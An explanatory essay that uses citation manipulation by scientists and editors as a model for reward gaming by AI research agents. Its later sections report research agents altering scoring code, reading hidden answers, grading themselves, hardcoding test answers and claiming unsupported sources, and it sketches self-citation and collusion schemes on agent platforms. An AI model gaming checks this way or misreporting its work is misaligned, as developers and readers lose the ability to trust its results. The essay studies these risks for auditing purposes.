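# Citation manipulation in science as a model for reward gaming by AI research agents

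## Citations as credit, and what it means to game them

Citation manipulation means raising citation counts other than by producing research that people have reason to cite. Some scientists, journal editors and publishers do it because hiring committees, funders and prospective authors treat the counts as a sign of good science. It is relevant to AI safety because developers have to score the work of research agents, which are AI systems that carry out several stages of research, such as choosing ideas, running experiments, citing sources and writing papers. One option is a credit-based metric, which scores work by the recognition it gets from others, such as citations, rather than by checking it directly. Scientists have worked under such metrics for decades, and some have found ways to inflate their scores.

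A citation points readers to the source of a claim so they can check it, and it gives credit for the work. Scientists publish their findings in return for recognition from their peers, which tends to bring posts, money and equipment. In the seventeenth century Henry Oldenburg, who edited the *Transactions* of the Royal Society, persuaded secretive investigators to publish by promising them public credit for what they disclosed. Citations can serve both purposes without being counted, and counting began much later, for a modest purpose.

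### From library tool to career score

According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the Journal Impact Factor (JIF) to help them choose journals for the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. Clarivate now publishes the JIF every year. Librarians used it to decide which journals to buy. Garfield made it clear that the JIF was not suitable for evaluating individuals, but universities went on to use it for that.

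In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019) looked for mentions of the journal impact factor (JIF) in 864 documents on promotion and tenure from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. The JIF or a close equivalent appeared in the documents of 40% of the research-intensive universities, 18% of those that mainly grant master's degrees, and none of the undergraduate colleges. Of the 30 institutions that mentioned it, 26 supported its use in at least one document, and 19 linked it to quality. An institute at Loyola University scored each paper by multiplying the JIF of its journal by the paper's own citations. Under that rule, the same paper with 30 citations would earn 60 points in a journal with a JIF of 2.0 and 120 points in a journal with a JIF of 4.0.

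Metrics appeal to promotion committees partly because looking up a journal is quicker than reading the article. Committee members cannot all be experts in the candidate's field, and they may have many candidates to assess, a point that *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* takes from critics of using metrics this way. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, observe that metrics are also cheap and look objective, which people hope will curb favouritism.

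Not every scientist's career depends on a citation count, though. Lim and colleagues examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries. They estimate that 92% use some quantitative measure of research output, but only about 27% mention citations, compared with 63% for patents and 62% for the number of publications. Written policies may understate the role of citations, since they can't show how committees decide in practice. In a survey of almost 500 biologists who had served on grant or hiring panels, most admitted to relying on journal prestige, according to Times Higher Education's *Journal impact factors still exert ‘undue influence’* (2026). Authors, in turn, seek out such journals. Future Campus reported that health and medical researchers surveyed by Adrian Barnett and colleagues wanted to publish in journals with high or moderate impact factors. Journals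 therefore have their own motive to raise their JIFs, because a higher JIF attracts authors.

### Computing the JIF and the h-index

The JIF is an average, with one oddity. For 2025 the formula is:

JIF (2025) = citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of citable items the journal published in 2023 and 2024

Citable items are articles and reviews. The JIF window is the two years before the JIF year, so for 2025 it is 2023 and 2024. If a journal published 100 citable items in the window, and its output from those years received a total of 200 citations in 2025, its JIF is 200 ÷ 100 = 2.0. Twenty more citations to work from the window would raise the JIF to 2.2, but a citation to a 2019 paper would not change it.

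The numerator of the journal impact factor (JIF) includes citations to letters and editorials, but the denominator leaves those items out. Twenty citations to an editorial therefore add as much to the numerator as twenty citations to an article, while the editorial adds nothing to the denominator. Gaining or losing a few citations also changes a small journal's JIF more than a large one's. Since its 2025 release, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers. In its worked examples of the change, a journal with 10 citable items loses two citations and falls from 1.0 to 0.8, while a journal with 1,015 citable items loses four of its 4,810 citations and stays at 4.7.

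The best-known score for individual scientists is the h-index, which Hirsch proposed in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least four citations but only three have at least five. Hirsch suggested, "with large error bars", that an h-index of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university and 18 for a full professorship. He also warned that a single number gives only a rough picture of a person, and that committees should remember this when making life-changing decisions.

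Hirsch thought that self-citation would distort *h* less than it distorts a total citation count, since extra citations to papers far above or far below the threshold don't change *h*. This is true if the self-citations are random, but Hirsch also noted that a scientist who wants a higher *h* will target the papers just below the threshold. In the example above, one more citation to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth raise *h* from 4 to 5, an increase of 25%, while the total rises by 10%.

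### Goodhart's law and a definition of gaming

Goodhart's law describes what happened to citation counts. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The best-known version of the law comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

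In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, Fire and Guestrin (2018) analyzed more than 120 million papers and argued that citation counts, the h-index and the journal impact factor (JIF) have all deteriorated as measures. Part of their evidence is that the number of papers has grown sharply and reference lists have become longer. Both trends would raise citation counts even if every author were honest, so they are clearer evidence that the measures have deteriorated than that anyone exploited them.

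David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Three of them require no cheating. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorers are partly there for other reasons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A committee that hires the most-cited candidate will likewise sometimes hire someone who was lucky or who works in a crowded field. In the extremal kind, the correlation holds across the ordinary range but breaks down at the far end. In the causal kind, the measure does not produce the goal, just as raising a paper's citation count does not improve the paper. The adversarial kind is the only one in which somebody sets out to exploit the measure. An auditor who finds that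 a citation count no longer tracks quality has found an instance of Goodhart's law, which does not by itself show that anyone manipulated the count.

AI researchers usually speak of reward hacking or specification gaming, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Reward gaming is a convenient name for the same behavior in both people and software. It means raising the score one is judged by without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

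Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They start with two reward functions, a proxy and the true objective, and a set of behaviours open to the agent. The proxy is hackable if the set contains two behaviours that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders. To apply this to citations, write *C*(*a*) for the citations that someone can expect from a course of action *a*, and *V*(*a*) for its expected scientific value. The citation count can be gamed if there are two available courses of action, *a* and *b*, with

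*C*(*a*) < *C*(*b*) and *V*(*a*) > *V*(*b*).

Switching from *a* to *b* then raises the score and lowers the thing that people wanted from it.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 and is worth 2. For citations, suppose a researcher has a free month. Running a missing control experiment would settle a real doubt about a published result and bring in five citations. Offering to swap references with colleagues would settle nothing and bring in fifteen. The second plan scores higher on *C* but lower on *V*, so the count can be gamed.

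Adding three needless self-citations to a finished paper raises *C* but arguably leaves *V* unchanged, so strictly it does not meet the definition, which requires the true objective to fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. But if padding raises the count without changing quality, then padding combined with slightly worse work will still raise the count while quality falls. Skalse and colleagues prove a related general result. When an agent can choose among all stochastic policies, meaning all ways of mixing its actions at random, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks those policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

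Practical metrics can still be useful despite that result. If developers restrict an agent to a finite list of behaviours, there are always safe proxies that are not mere copies of the true objective, so what the agent can do matters as much as how its developers score it. Hackability also means only that hacking could happen, and Skalse and colleagues write that it "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately constructed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. But the same literature also shows that the proxy and the true reward may rise together at first, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. A citation count that agreed with expert judgement last year may therefore stop agreeing with it under heavier optimisation.

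### Self-citation, error and fraud

The formal definition does not mention intent. This helps when comparing people with software, but it leaves an auditor to distinguish gaming from several other things that look like it in the data.

Self-citation is the most common way to game citation counts, but it can also be honest. A group that has worked on one problem for ten years will cite itself often, because its readers need to know where the method and the earlier measurements came from. A sensible test is whether the author would have included the reference if nobody counted references. Honest and padded self-citations add equally to the count. Excluding them all would remove the honest ones, and including them all would keep the padding, so telling them apart requires reading the paper or comparing it with what is normal in the field.

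Counting errors can inflate a citation metric far more than someone gaming it would dare to. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, calculated JIF-like scores from open citation records and came across the case of the taxonomy journal *Zootaxa*. A biodiversity database registers a record for each download of its data, and each record lists the datasets and taxonomic publications behind the download. If these lists had been counted as ordinary citations, they would have supplied 99.8% of the citations in the numerator of *Zootaxa*'s 2020 score and pushed that score above 600. Nobody had gamed the metric, since the downloads were real and the references were legitimate, but the JIF doesn't count references of this kind.

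Research fraud and citation manipulation can each occur without the other. A paper with invented data may have an impeccable reference list and be cited in good faith, while a sound paper may include a dozen references that its author traded for favours. Inventing a result to attract citations does meet the definition of gaming, since the count goes up and the science gets worse. The two are still worth separating because auditors find fabricated data by checking the work, and find bought or coerced citations by checking who cites whom and why. Clarivate is also cautious about motive. When it withholds a JIF because a journal's citation pattern distorts the figure, it reports the pattern and accuses no one of wrongdoing.

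### The comparison with research agents

Scientists and research agents differ in so many ways that a loose analogy between them would be worth little. The comparison is better put as an argument, so that it is clear where it could fail:

1. The scored party can influence the metric by means other than better work.
2. Something that the party is selected or trained for depends on the metric.
3. Checking is weak, or it comes late.
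4. So there is pressure towards gaming the metric, and the routes that scientists have used are a reasonable place to start looking for it.

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise among scientists. Authors choose their own references. Editors can demand references to their own journals, which *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (Wilhite and Fong, 2012) calls coercive citation. One journal can also direct a concentrated stream of citations at another, a practice known as citation stacking. More sophisticated metrics may be open to gaming too. BARON is a new score for the citations that a researcher receives from outside their own network. Its creator expects people to optimise for it if evaluators adopt it, and *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) lists some ways to do so, such as publishing under several versions of one's name, rotating affiliations, or arranging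 mutual citation with people whom the tool does not recognise as connected.

The second premise covers selection as well as conscious ambition. Some scientists chase citations because a promotion depends on them. Others have habits that happen to produce high counts, get the job for that reason, and pass the habits on to their students, so selection spreads the habits without anyone scheming. An AI agent's behavior would also depend on citations if its reward were trained on citation data, or if a developer used citations to choose which version of the agent to keep.

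In the third premise, "late" means late relative to the decision that uses the metric. Clarivate withholds JIFs once a year, after the citations have appeared. Mohasel Arjomandi found that a statistical test on open data sometimes flagged a journal years before Clarivate listed it for stacking. A flag shows only that a pattern is unusual, but if some of those early flags were right, authors and committees relied on a distorted number in the years between.

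Evidence that scientists satisfy the three premises does not show that a particular research agent does, and each premise can fail separately. An agent might have no way to affect the citations that make up its score. A dashboard might display a citation count that no training run or selection decision uses. A reviewer might check every reference before the score is used. Predicting an agent's behavior from the human record therefore requires establishing each premise for the pipeline in question.

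## Where credit enters a research agent's reward

An auditor should start by tracing where credit enters an agent's reward. There are four possible arrangements, and gaming would look different in each.

| Where the credit enters | What earns the reward | What gaming would involve |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model trained on past citations | A prediction that the idea or paper would be highly cited | Writing whatever the model associates with highly cited work |
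| Live citations or reputation | Citations that the agent's papers actually receive | Citing itself, trading citations, or working with other agents |
| Automated reviewers | A score from a model that reads the paper | Writing what the reviewer model favours, including references that look thorough |
| A human user who collects the credit | The user's approval, or nothing beyond following instructions | Citing the user's work because the user asks for it or tends to approve of it |

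A reward model is trained to predict a judgement, and developers use its predictions as the reward when they train another model, such as a research agent. If the reward model was trained on past citations, the agent cannot add to them, so self-citation and citation trading would earn it no reward during training. The agent can affect its reward only by changing the text that the reward model scores. If the reward instead counts new citations as they appear, the agent can use all the methods that people use to manipulate citations.

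### Two systems trained on past citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained two language models. The first, Scientific Judge, predicts which of two papers has more citations. The second, Scientific Thinker, proposes research ideas and gets its reward from the judge. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers took 2.1 million papers that had appeared on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair only if one paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.
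2. The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of a pair, reasons in writing, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The second model reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and an abstract.
4. The judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. Its instructions ask which would have more citations if both came out at the same time.
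5. Each idea's reward is its win rate, and training makes the ideas with above-average rewards more likely.

For a group of *G* ideas, the reward for idea *i* is

*r*(*i*) = [1 ÷ (*G* − 1)] × Σ *s*(*i*, *j*), summed over every other idea *j*,

where *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the judge prefers *i* to *j* and 0 if it does not. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. The reward came from a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, which scored 77.3%, up from 58.1%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to name the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The test pairs were fairly easy, because one paper always had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Eight ideas from one model about one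 paper may differ much less, so the judge could be less accurate on them.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used categories instead of pairs. They took about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and divided each paper's citations by its age in years. A language model then extracted each paper's research goal and idea, leaving out the results. Their reward model reads a goal and an idea and predicts one of five citation-rate categories, which sets the reward.

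| Bin | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | up to 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

A four-year-old paper with 56 citations averages 14 a year, which puts it in the medium bin. Four more citations would move it to the high bin.

The reward model predicted the exact bin for 48.0% of test papers and was within one bin for 90.6%. GPT-5, with no training on the task, predicted the exact bin for 27.7%, and guessing would get about 20%. Kale and colleagues first trained the idea generator to imitate ideas from real papers. They then had it propose four ideas for each goal, and training favoured those that the reward model scored above the average of the four. They trained the reward model and the generator on separate halves of the data to reduce the chance that the generator would benefit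 from papers the reward model had memorised.

Three OpenAI models then judged whether each generated idea was impactful, using the idea from the real paper as a reference. By majority vote, 30.66% of the original model's ideas passed. The share fell to 26.61% after imitation and rose to 51.66% after training with the reward model. All three judges ranked the final model first, but GPT-5.1 passed 19.9% of its ideas while GPT-4.1 passed 81.8%, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the 51.66%. Neither team carried out its system's ideas, so neither result shows that the ideas would attract citations.

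### Merit or surface cues

One of these reward models might score an idea highly because the idea is good, or because its description resembles those of highly cited papers. Even a perfect predictor of citations would favour crowded fields and reusable methods, which attract citations for reasons besides merit.

Tong and colleagues ran two controls for the most obvious cues. The first used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair coming from the same computer science faculty member, subfield and quarter of the year. The second used 245 pairs with closely similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The judge is therefore unlikely to have learned only to recognise famous authors or popular topics, though the researchers accept that their controls can't remove every bias in citation data.

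The judge's training also helped it predict peer reviews. Given pairs of submissions to a machine-learning conference, the 4-billion-parameter judge picked the one with the better reviews 79.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% before training. This was an easy test, though, because each pair matched a submission near the top of the ratings with one near the bottom. The same judge did much worse in biology, where training raised its accuracy on 160 pairs of preprints from 53.1% to 56.3%, a difference of five pairs. Random guessing would again score 25%, so the judge had some skill in biology, but it had most of that skill before the citation training.

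The evidence of surface cues is stronger in the other system. Kale and colleagues trained simple classifiers on word frequencies, and the best one reached 36.2% accuracy. A classifier given only the research goal, without the idea, reached 34.5%. Vocabulary and topic alone can beat guessing by a wide margin. Dividing citations by a paper's age does not correct for differences between subfields, which may be why the goal is so informative. Part of this bias cancels out during training because the four ideas in a group share a goal and are compared only with each other, but an idea can still use the vocabulary of a more fashionable subfield.

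They also criticise the earlier system for comparing papers with different goals, which they think makes its judge sensitive to the wording of results and the popularity of topics. They leave results out of their own data. But one sample idea from their trained generator, a design for spotting fake faces, includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although it was only a proposal. One example can't show that training taught the model to make such claims. An auditor could test for this by deleting the claimed results from a batch of ideas and checking whether their scores fall.

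The results of Tong and colleagues also call for caution because language models supplied both the rewards and the verdicts, so the test can't separate better ideas from a style that language models rate highly. They asked three other language models which of two ideas would attract more citations. The 30-billion-parameter idea generator beat its untrained version in 81.5% of these comparisons when the citation-trained judge supplied its reward, and in 73.0% when the same judge supplied the reward before any citation training. About three quarters of the gain over an even split therefore came without any citation data. Some of that may reflect better ideas, and some may reflect style.

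All the controls used papers by people who were not writing for the judge. An agent in training repeatedly produces text and keeps what scores well, so it can find weaknesses that ordinary papers rarely expose. Checking a reward model's accuracy on human papers is necessary, but that accuracy is weak evidence of how the model will perform once an agent has optimised against it.

Past manipulation can also enter the training data. Suppose two similar papers have 14 and 16 citations, a gap too small for the pairing rules, so the pair is excluded. If the first paper's author adds ten needless self-citations, the counts become 24 and 16, and the pair qualifies with the padded paper as the winner. Removing self-citations before training would fix this case, but not one where the author got the ten citations by trading with colleagues. The agent is then rewarded for whatever the padded papers have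 in common, even though it never manipulates anything itself.

### Live citations between agents

Agents can already publish for one another on AgentRxiv, a shared preprint server where AI laboratories, each a team of language-model agents, upload their papers and read those of others (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025). The search engine returns the papers whose text most closely matches the query, so citation counts do not affect which papers other agents find.

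In the first experiment, one agent laboratory wrote 40 papers on prompting methods, drawing on its own earlier papers, and raised a small model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 70.2% to 78.2%. The researchers measured progress by that accuracy, so agents gained nothing from citations. That would change if a developer rewarded agents for being read or cited. Agents write all the papers on the server and can read each other's new papers immediately, so they would both give and receive the credit. They could also attract readers by writing text that matches common searches.

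In *Traxia*, Dogah (2026) proposes a publishing platform on which agents earn reputation from citations. Each agent would have an "agent h-index", calculated from citations on the platform in the same way as Hirsch's h-index. The index would determine the agent's tier, from bronze to platinum, and whether it could post rewards for answering research questions or bet its reputation on research outcomes. Traxia is a design with a partial prototype, and the paper reports no empirical results.

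Dogah expects agents to inflate the index by citing themselves, since software can do this at scale. To counter this, Dogah proposes counting each self-citation as 0.1 of a citation and treating citations between agents with the same human owner as self-citations. A paper with 4 outside citations and 30 self-citations would then have a count of 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 7 citations.

The discount makes self-citation more expensive without stopping it. Suppose an agent publishes *N* papers, each of which cites all its predecessors, and nobody else cites any of them. Paper number *k* then has *N* − *k* self-citations, which count as 0.1 × (*N* − *k*). The agent has an index of *h* if its first *h* papers each count at least *h* citations:

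0.1 × (*N* − *h*) ≥ *h*, which means *N* ≥ 11*h*.

The agent would need 110 papers to reach an index of 10, the bottom of the range that Hirsch suggested for tenure, compared with only 20 papers if there were no discount. Writing 90 extra papers would deter most people, but it might take an agent very little effort. The main obstacle would be Traxia's review process, in which a human makes the final decision on every paper.

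Collusion would be easier. Citations between agents with different owners count in full, so ten papers by a partner's agent, each citing the same ten papers, would also produce an index of 10. One person with several registered identities could do this alone. Dogah would require some owners to find an outside researcher to vouch for the registration, and that researcher would lose reputation if the record proved false. Dogah calls a fabricated record backed by a colluding researcher "an open problem".

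AI authors can also receive citations in the ordinary literature. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) invented an AI scholar called Rachel So, gave her a Google Scholar profile, and used language models to generate more than ten papers in her name. Publishers do not accept AI authors, so the team put the papers on a web server where Google Scholar could find them. The first paper appeared on 11 March 2025. On 16 August, a computer science journal invited Rachel So to review a paper, and the team declined the invitation. On 26 August, a bachelor's thesis cited her work. Each paper disclosed that its author was an AI, but the profile did not make this obvious.

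Humans ran Project Rachel throughout, and the citations did not feed back into any model's training. The project is evidence that an AI identity can collect credit, but it does not show what an agent would do if that credit were its reward. It also suggests that somebody could easily set up such identities for worse purposes. Monperrus and colleagues themselves list the manipulation of citation networks among the dangers of AI authorship.

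### Automated reviewers and human users

Citations take time to accumulate, but an automated reviewer can score a paper as soon as an agent has written it. In Schmidgall and Moor's experiments, the agents in each laboratory use scores from a language model to guide revisions of their code and papers. An agent trained on such scores gains nothing from being cited, but it may gain from citing other papers if the reviewer model treats a long or prestigious reference list as a sign of careful work.

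Whether a reviewer can catch decorative references depends on what it can inspect. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a research agent built tests for other AI systems, and a language model checked the quality of each test. In one case the agent listed a chapter of a causal inference textbook as a source, but the file it had saved was the home page of a school of public health. The agent was claiming support it did not have rather than inflating anyone's citations. The checker noticed the mismatch because it had access to the saved file, and a reviewer with only the finished text could not have made the comparison.

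The fourth arrangement is the hardest to spot in a reward function, because the agent receives no credit. A scientist uses the agent to choose topics or draft papers, publishes under their own name, and collects the citations. Kale and colleagues warn that people could use systems like theirs to game academic incentives, by generating ideas that favor attention or expected citations over reproducibility and lasting value. Here the motive is the user's, and the agent makes an old practice easier.

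An agent could also game citations without being asked to. If a developer trains a writing agent on users' approval, and users tend to approve of drafts that cite their own papers, the agent could learn to cite whoever is using it, even though the reward includes no citation count. This is a conjecture, but an auditor can easily test it by giving the agent the same draft under different users' names and comparing the reference lists.

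### How often agents game research scores

The best measurements of gaming by research agents concern experimental scores. They show whether agents exploit a weak measure when nobody has asked them to, but not how often an agent would inflate citations.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 language models one attempt at each of 38 research tasks. They instructed each agent to reach a passing score, without inviting or prohibiting gaming. An evaluator then examined the whole session, helped by automatic checks for signs of gaming such as reading the hidden answers or altering the scoring program.

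Eighteen of the tasks were narrow and required a working piece of software. The other twenty were open-ended, covering more of the research process and letting agents make claims that left little trace in code. Agents gamed 2.9% of attempts at the narrow tasks and 30.5% of attempts at the open-ended ones. Every model gamed at least three tasks, but the type of task explained much more of the variation in gaming than the choice of model did. One task asked agents to certify a model's performance, and every agent that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

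Gaming often started late. In the 51 sessions where the researchers could identify its first sign, that sign appeared a median of 71% of the way through. In 27 of these sessions, it was linked to something the agent had come across, such as exposed answers or a loose scoring rule. An explicit ban might make gaming less common, but Huang and colleagues did not test one. Other experiments in the same paper show that automated reviewers miss some gamed results.

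Zhong, Li and colleagues found something similar in real scientific code in *Automating ML for Science* (2026). In a pilot study, they gave an agent the original papers, code and data for 12 tasks from published benchmarks and asked it to improve the reported scores. The agent engaged in severe gaming on 5 of the 12. It reported results only for a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose its model, changed the scoring method, or wrote the desired outputs directly into the program. Twelve tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and a share of tasks isn't comparable with the share of attempts in the larger study.

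The researchers then repaired the code and data, kept the test set out of the agent's reach, had a separate agent calculate the scores, and added an auditing agent. In the main study, which covered 25 tasks and four agents, the auditors flagged no run. They are unlikely to have overlooked everything, since they had caught every known case from the pilot. Because several things changed at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of taking the scoring away from the agent.

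Citation metrics share some of the weaknesses of the open-ended tasks. The agent chooses its own references, and a needless one produces no error that a program could detect. But unlike a test score, a citation count also depends on what other authors do. A single agent publishing among humans can add only its own citations to the total. The 30.5% figure may be a better guide to a platform where agents write most of the papers, though applying it there would still be a guess.

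### Agents without careers

Citation gaming by scientists may be a useful guide to agents, even though agents don't want the posts and grants that scientists game citations to get. The usual argument is that selection can spread gaming among agents without intent, as it can among scientists. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath made this argument about human science in 2016.

The argument applies to agents only if versions of the agent differ in how much they game, gaming raises the score that developers use to choose between them, and the chosen version passes the habit on. It does not require any version to want anything. Suppose 10% of versions pad their references and developers keep a padding version twice as often as an honest one. After one round of selection, the padders' share is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. After five rounds, it is 78%.

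Auditing can reverse the spread of gaming. If gaming makes a version *k* times as likely to survive as one that doesn't game, and auditors catch and discard a fraction *c* of the gaming versions, then gaming spreads only when *k* × (1 − *c*) is greater than 1. To make gaming versions decline, auditors have to catch more than half of them when *k* = 2 and more than 80% when *k* = 5.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the argument. In its experiment, two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, worked on a program that identifies verses of the Quran in imperfect speech transcripts. The rule was to keep a change if it improved the score and undo it otherwise. In all three of its runs, Codex wrote answers to individual test items into the program, between 19 and 41 verse numbers per run. Its average error score was about a tenth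 of Claude's. Under the rule, these changes stayed because they improved the score, and they would have stayed whatever had led Codex to try them.

Claude worked under the same rule and put no memorised answers in its programs in any of its three runs. Selection can only spread a behavior that some version already tries, so an auditor needs to know both what agents propose and what the pipeline keeps. The memorised answers also disappeared from Codex's programs in a second study, after the researchers added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers, and isolated the runs from one another, all at once. The rule selected pieces of code while the underlying models stayed the same, so the experiment shows that a score can preserve gamed work, but not that gaming becomes more common from one generation of agents to the next.

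Training with a reward model is closer to what the argument requires, because it changes the model itself. In the system of Tong and colleagues, the model becomes more likely to produce an idea that wins most of its comparisons, whether it won on merit or phrasing. Zhong and colleagues likewise write that the gaming in their pilot "need not require malicious intent", since unclear metrics and missing data splits leave gaps that an optimiser can exploit.

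The objection holds for pipelines in which citations play no part in training or selection. It also partly holds for live citations in the human literature, because they arrive slowly. Rachel So's first citation took more than five months, and a developer may have replaced an agent several times before its citation record is informative. A reward model trained on past citations removes that delay, because it can score thousands of ideas in a single training run. On a server where agents cite each other, the delay could be only as long as it takes to write the next paper.

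## How editors and reviewers extract citations

Editors and reviewers can get citations from papers they did not write, because authors need their approval to publish. In coercive citation, an editor or reviewer demands citations that the paper does not need and that benefit the person asking. The author adds them to get the paper accepted, and readers of the published paper can't tell which references were added for that reason.

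An editor of the journal *Leukemia* wrote to an author whose paper was close to acceptance, "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references," and asked for more references to the journal, according to *How journals manipulate the importance of research* (2012). In that passage, the editor did not identify a missing paper or a claim that needed a source.

Wilhite and Fong defined coercive citation by what such requests leave out. In the wording that Controversies blog's *Coercive Self-Citation* quotes, a request is coercive if the editor meets three conditions:

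1. The editor does not indicate that the manuscript lacks attribution.
2. The editor suggests no particular articles, authors or body of work.
3. The editor only directs the author to cite the editor's own journal.

An editor who has spotted a real gap can usually name it, so a request that meets all three conditions is hard to defend. But the definition excludes other abuses. In the comments on The Scholarly Kitchen's *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (2012), one author described an editor who sent lists of the editor's own papers and books to cite. This is arguably worse than a vague request, but it does not meet the second condition because it names particular works.

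Another commenter reproduced a rejection letter in which the editor wrote that the paper belonged in a different journal, as "confirmed by the lack of references" to the editor's journal. The editor may have been right, since a paper that cites nothing from a journal may well suit another journal's readers better. But even though the editor didn't ask for citations, the recipient now knows to add them next time.

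### What authors reported

Wilhite and Fong surveyed American academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business. According to The Conversation, 40% of the 6,672 respondents knew about coercive citation, and half of those had experienced it themselves. Respondents named 175 journals as coercive, one of them 49 times.

The survey is less informative about how many authors gave in, because much of its evidence concerns what people expected to do. Although 86% of respondents considered coercion inappropriate, 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for coercion. Controversies blog reports that only 7% would refuse a coercive request. Legally Sociable's *Journal editors push authors to add citations to improve impact factors?* (2012) gives a similar figure but describes it as the share who thought researchers would resist. Neither figure counts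 actual refusals. Assistant professors were 5.5 percentage points more likely to give in than their seniors.

The survey was voluntary, and people with a grievance may have been keener to answer. They also had to remember events from the previous five years. The Scholarly Kitchen article acknowledged that some might have misread a request or blamed a journal with a similar title. By one reader's rough count, 52 of the journals on the list had only one accuser. Reports from dozens of people who independently named the same journal are much harder to explain away. The survey is therefore good evidence that coercion happens and that some journals did it repeatedly, but poor evidence of how common it is.

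*Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (Fong and Wilhite, 2017) extended the work to 18 disciplines, including medicine, engineering and physics. The survey went to more than 110,000 academics, and about 12,000 responded. In this larger sample, 14.1% said an editor had coerced them. The two surveys are not independent, because the second analysis reused some data from the first.

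The response rate was only 10.5%, so the true rate of coercion is very uncertain. Among everyone contacted, it could range from about 1.5% (0.105 × 14.1%), if nobody who ignored the survey had experienced coercion, to about 91%, if all of them had. Both extremes are implausible, but we can't tell from the responses alone whether the true figure is closer to 5% or 25%.

Even if the 14.1% figure is correct, it is a share of authors, and the share of papers would be much smaller. For example, an author who makes 20 submissions in five years, each with a 0.75% risk of a coercive request, would have a 14% chance of receiving at least one.

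Comparisons between groups of respondents are more useful, provided that the groups did not differ much in who chose to reply. The odds of having experienced coercion were 42% higher for assistant professors than for full professors, and each additional co-author lowered the odds by about 9%. Fong and Wilhite had predicted both results, reasoning that junior academics need publications more and are less likely to complain, and that coercing a paper with few authors creates fewer witnesses. The pattern is consistent with editors choosing their targets carefully, though the survey provides no direct evidence of how they chose.

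The odds also differed widely by field, at 3.9 times the cross-disciplinary average in marketing and a fifth of it in mathematics. Wilhite's *False investigators and coercive citation are widespread in academic research* offers a partial explanation. When one journal climbs the rankings by coercing authors, honest journals in its field fall, which gives their editors a reason to do the same.

Respondents were more likely to name highly ranked journals as coercive, although Fong and Wilhite had expected low-ranked journals to coerce most because they have less reputation to lose. Editors of highly ranked journals may be especially eager to raise their journals' ranks, or earlier coercion may have raised those ranks already, and the data fit both explanations.

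### Padding before anyone asks

Fong and colleagues (2023) surveyed authors and concluded that agreeing to an editor's request for citations improved a paper's chances of acceptance. Timing may explain part of that link. Barnett notes in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* that authors were more likely to comply when the request concerned a later version of the paper, which may already have been closer to acceptance.

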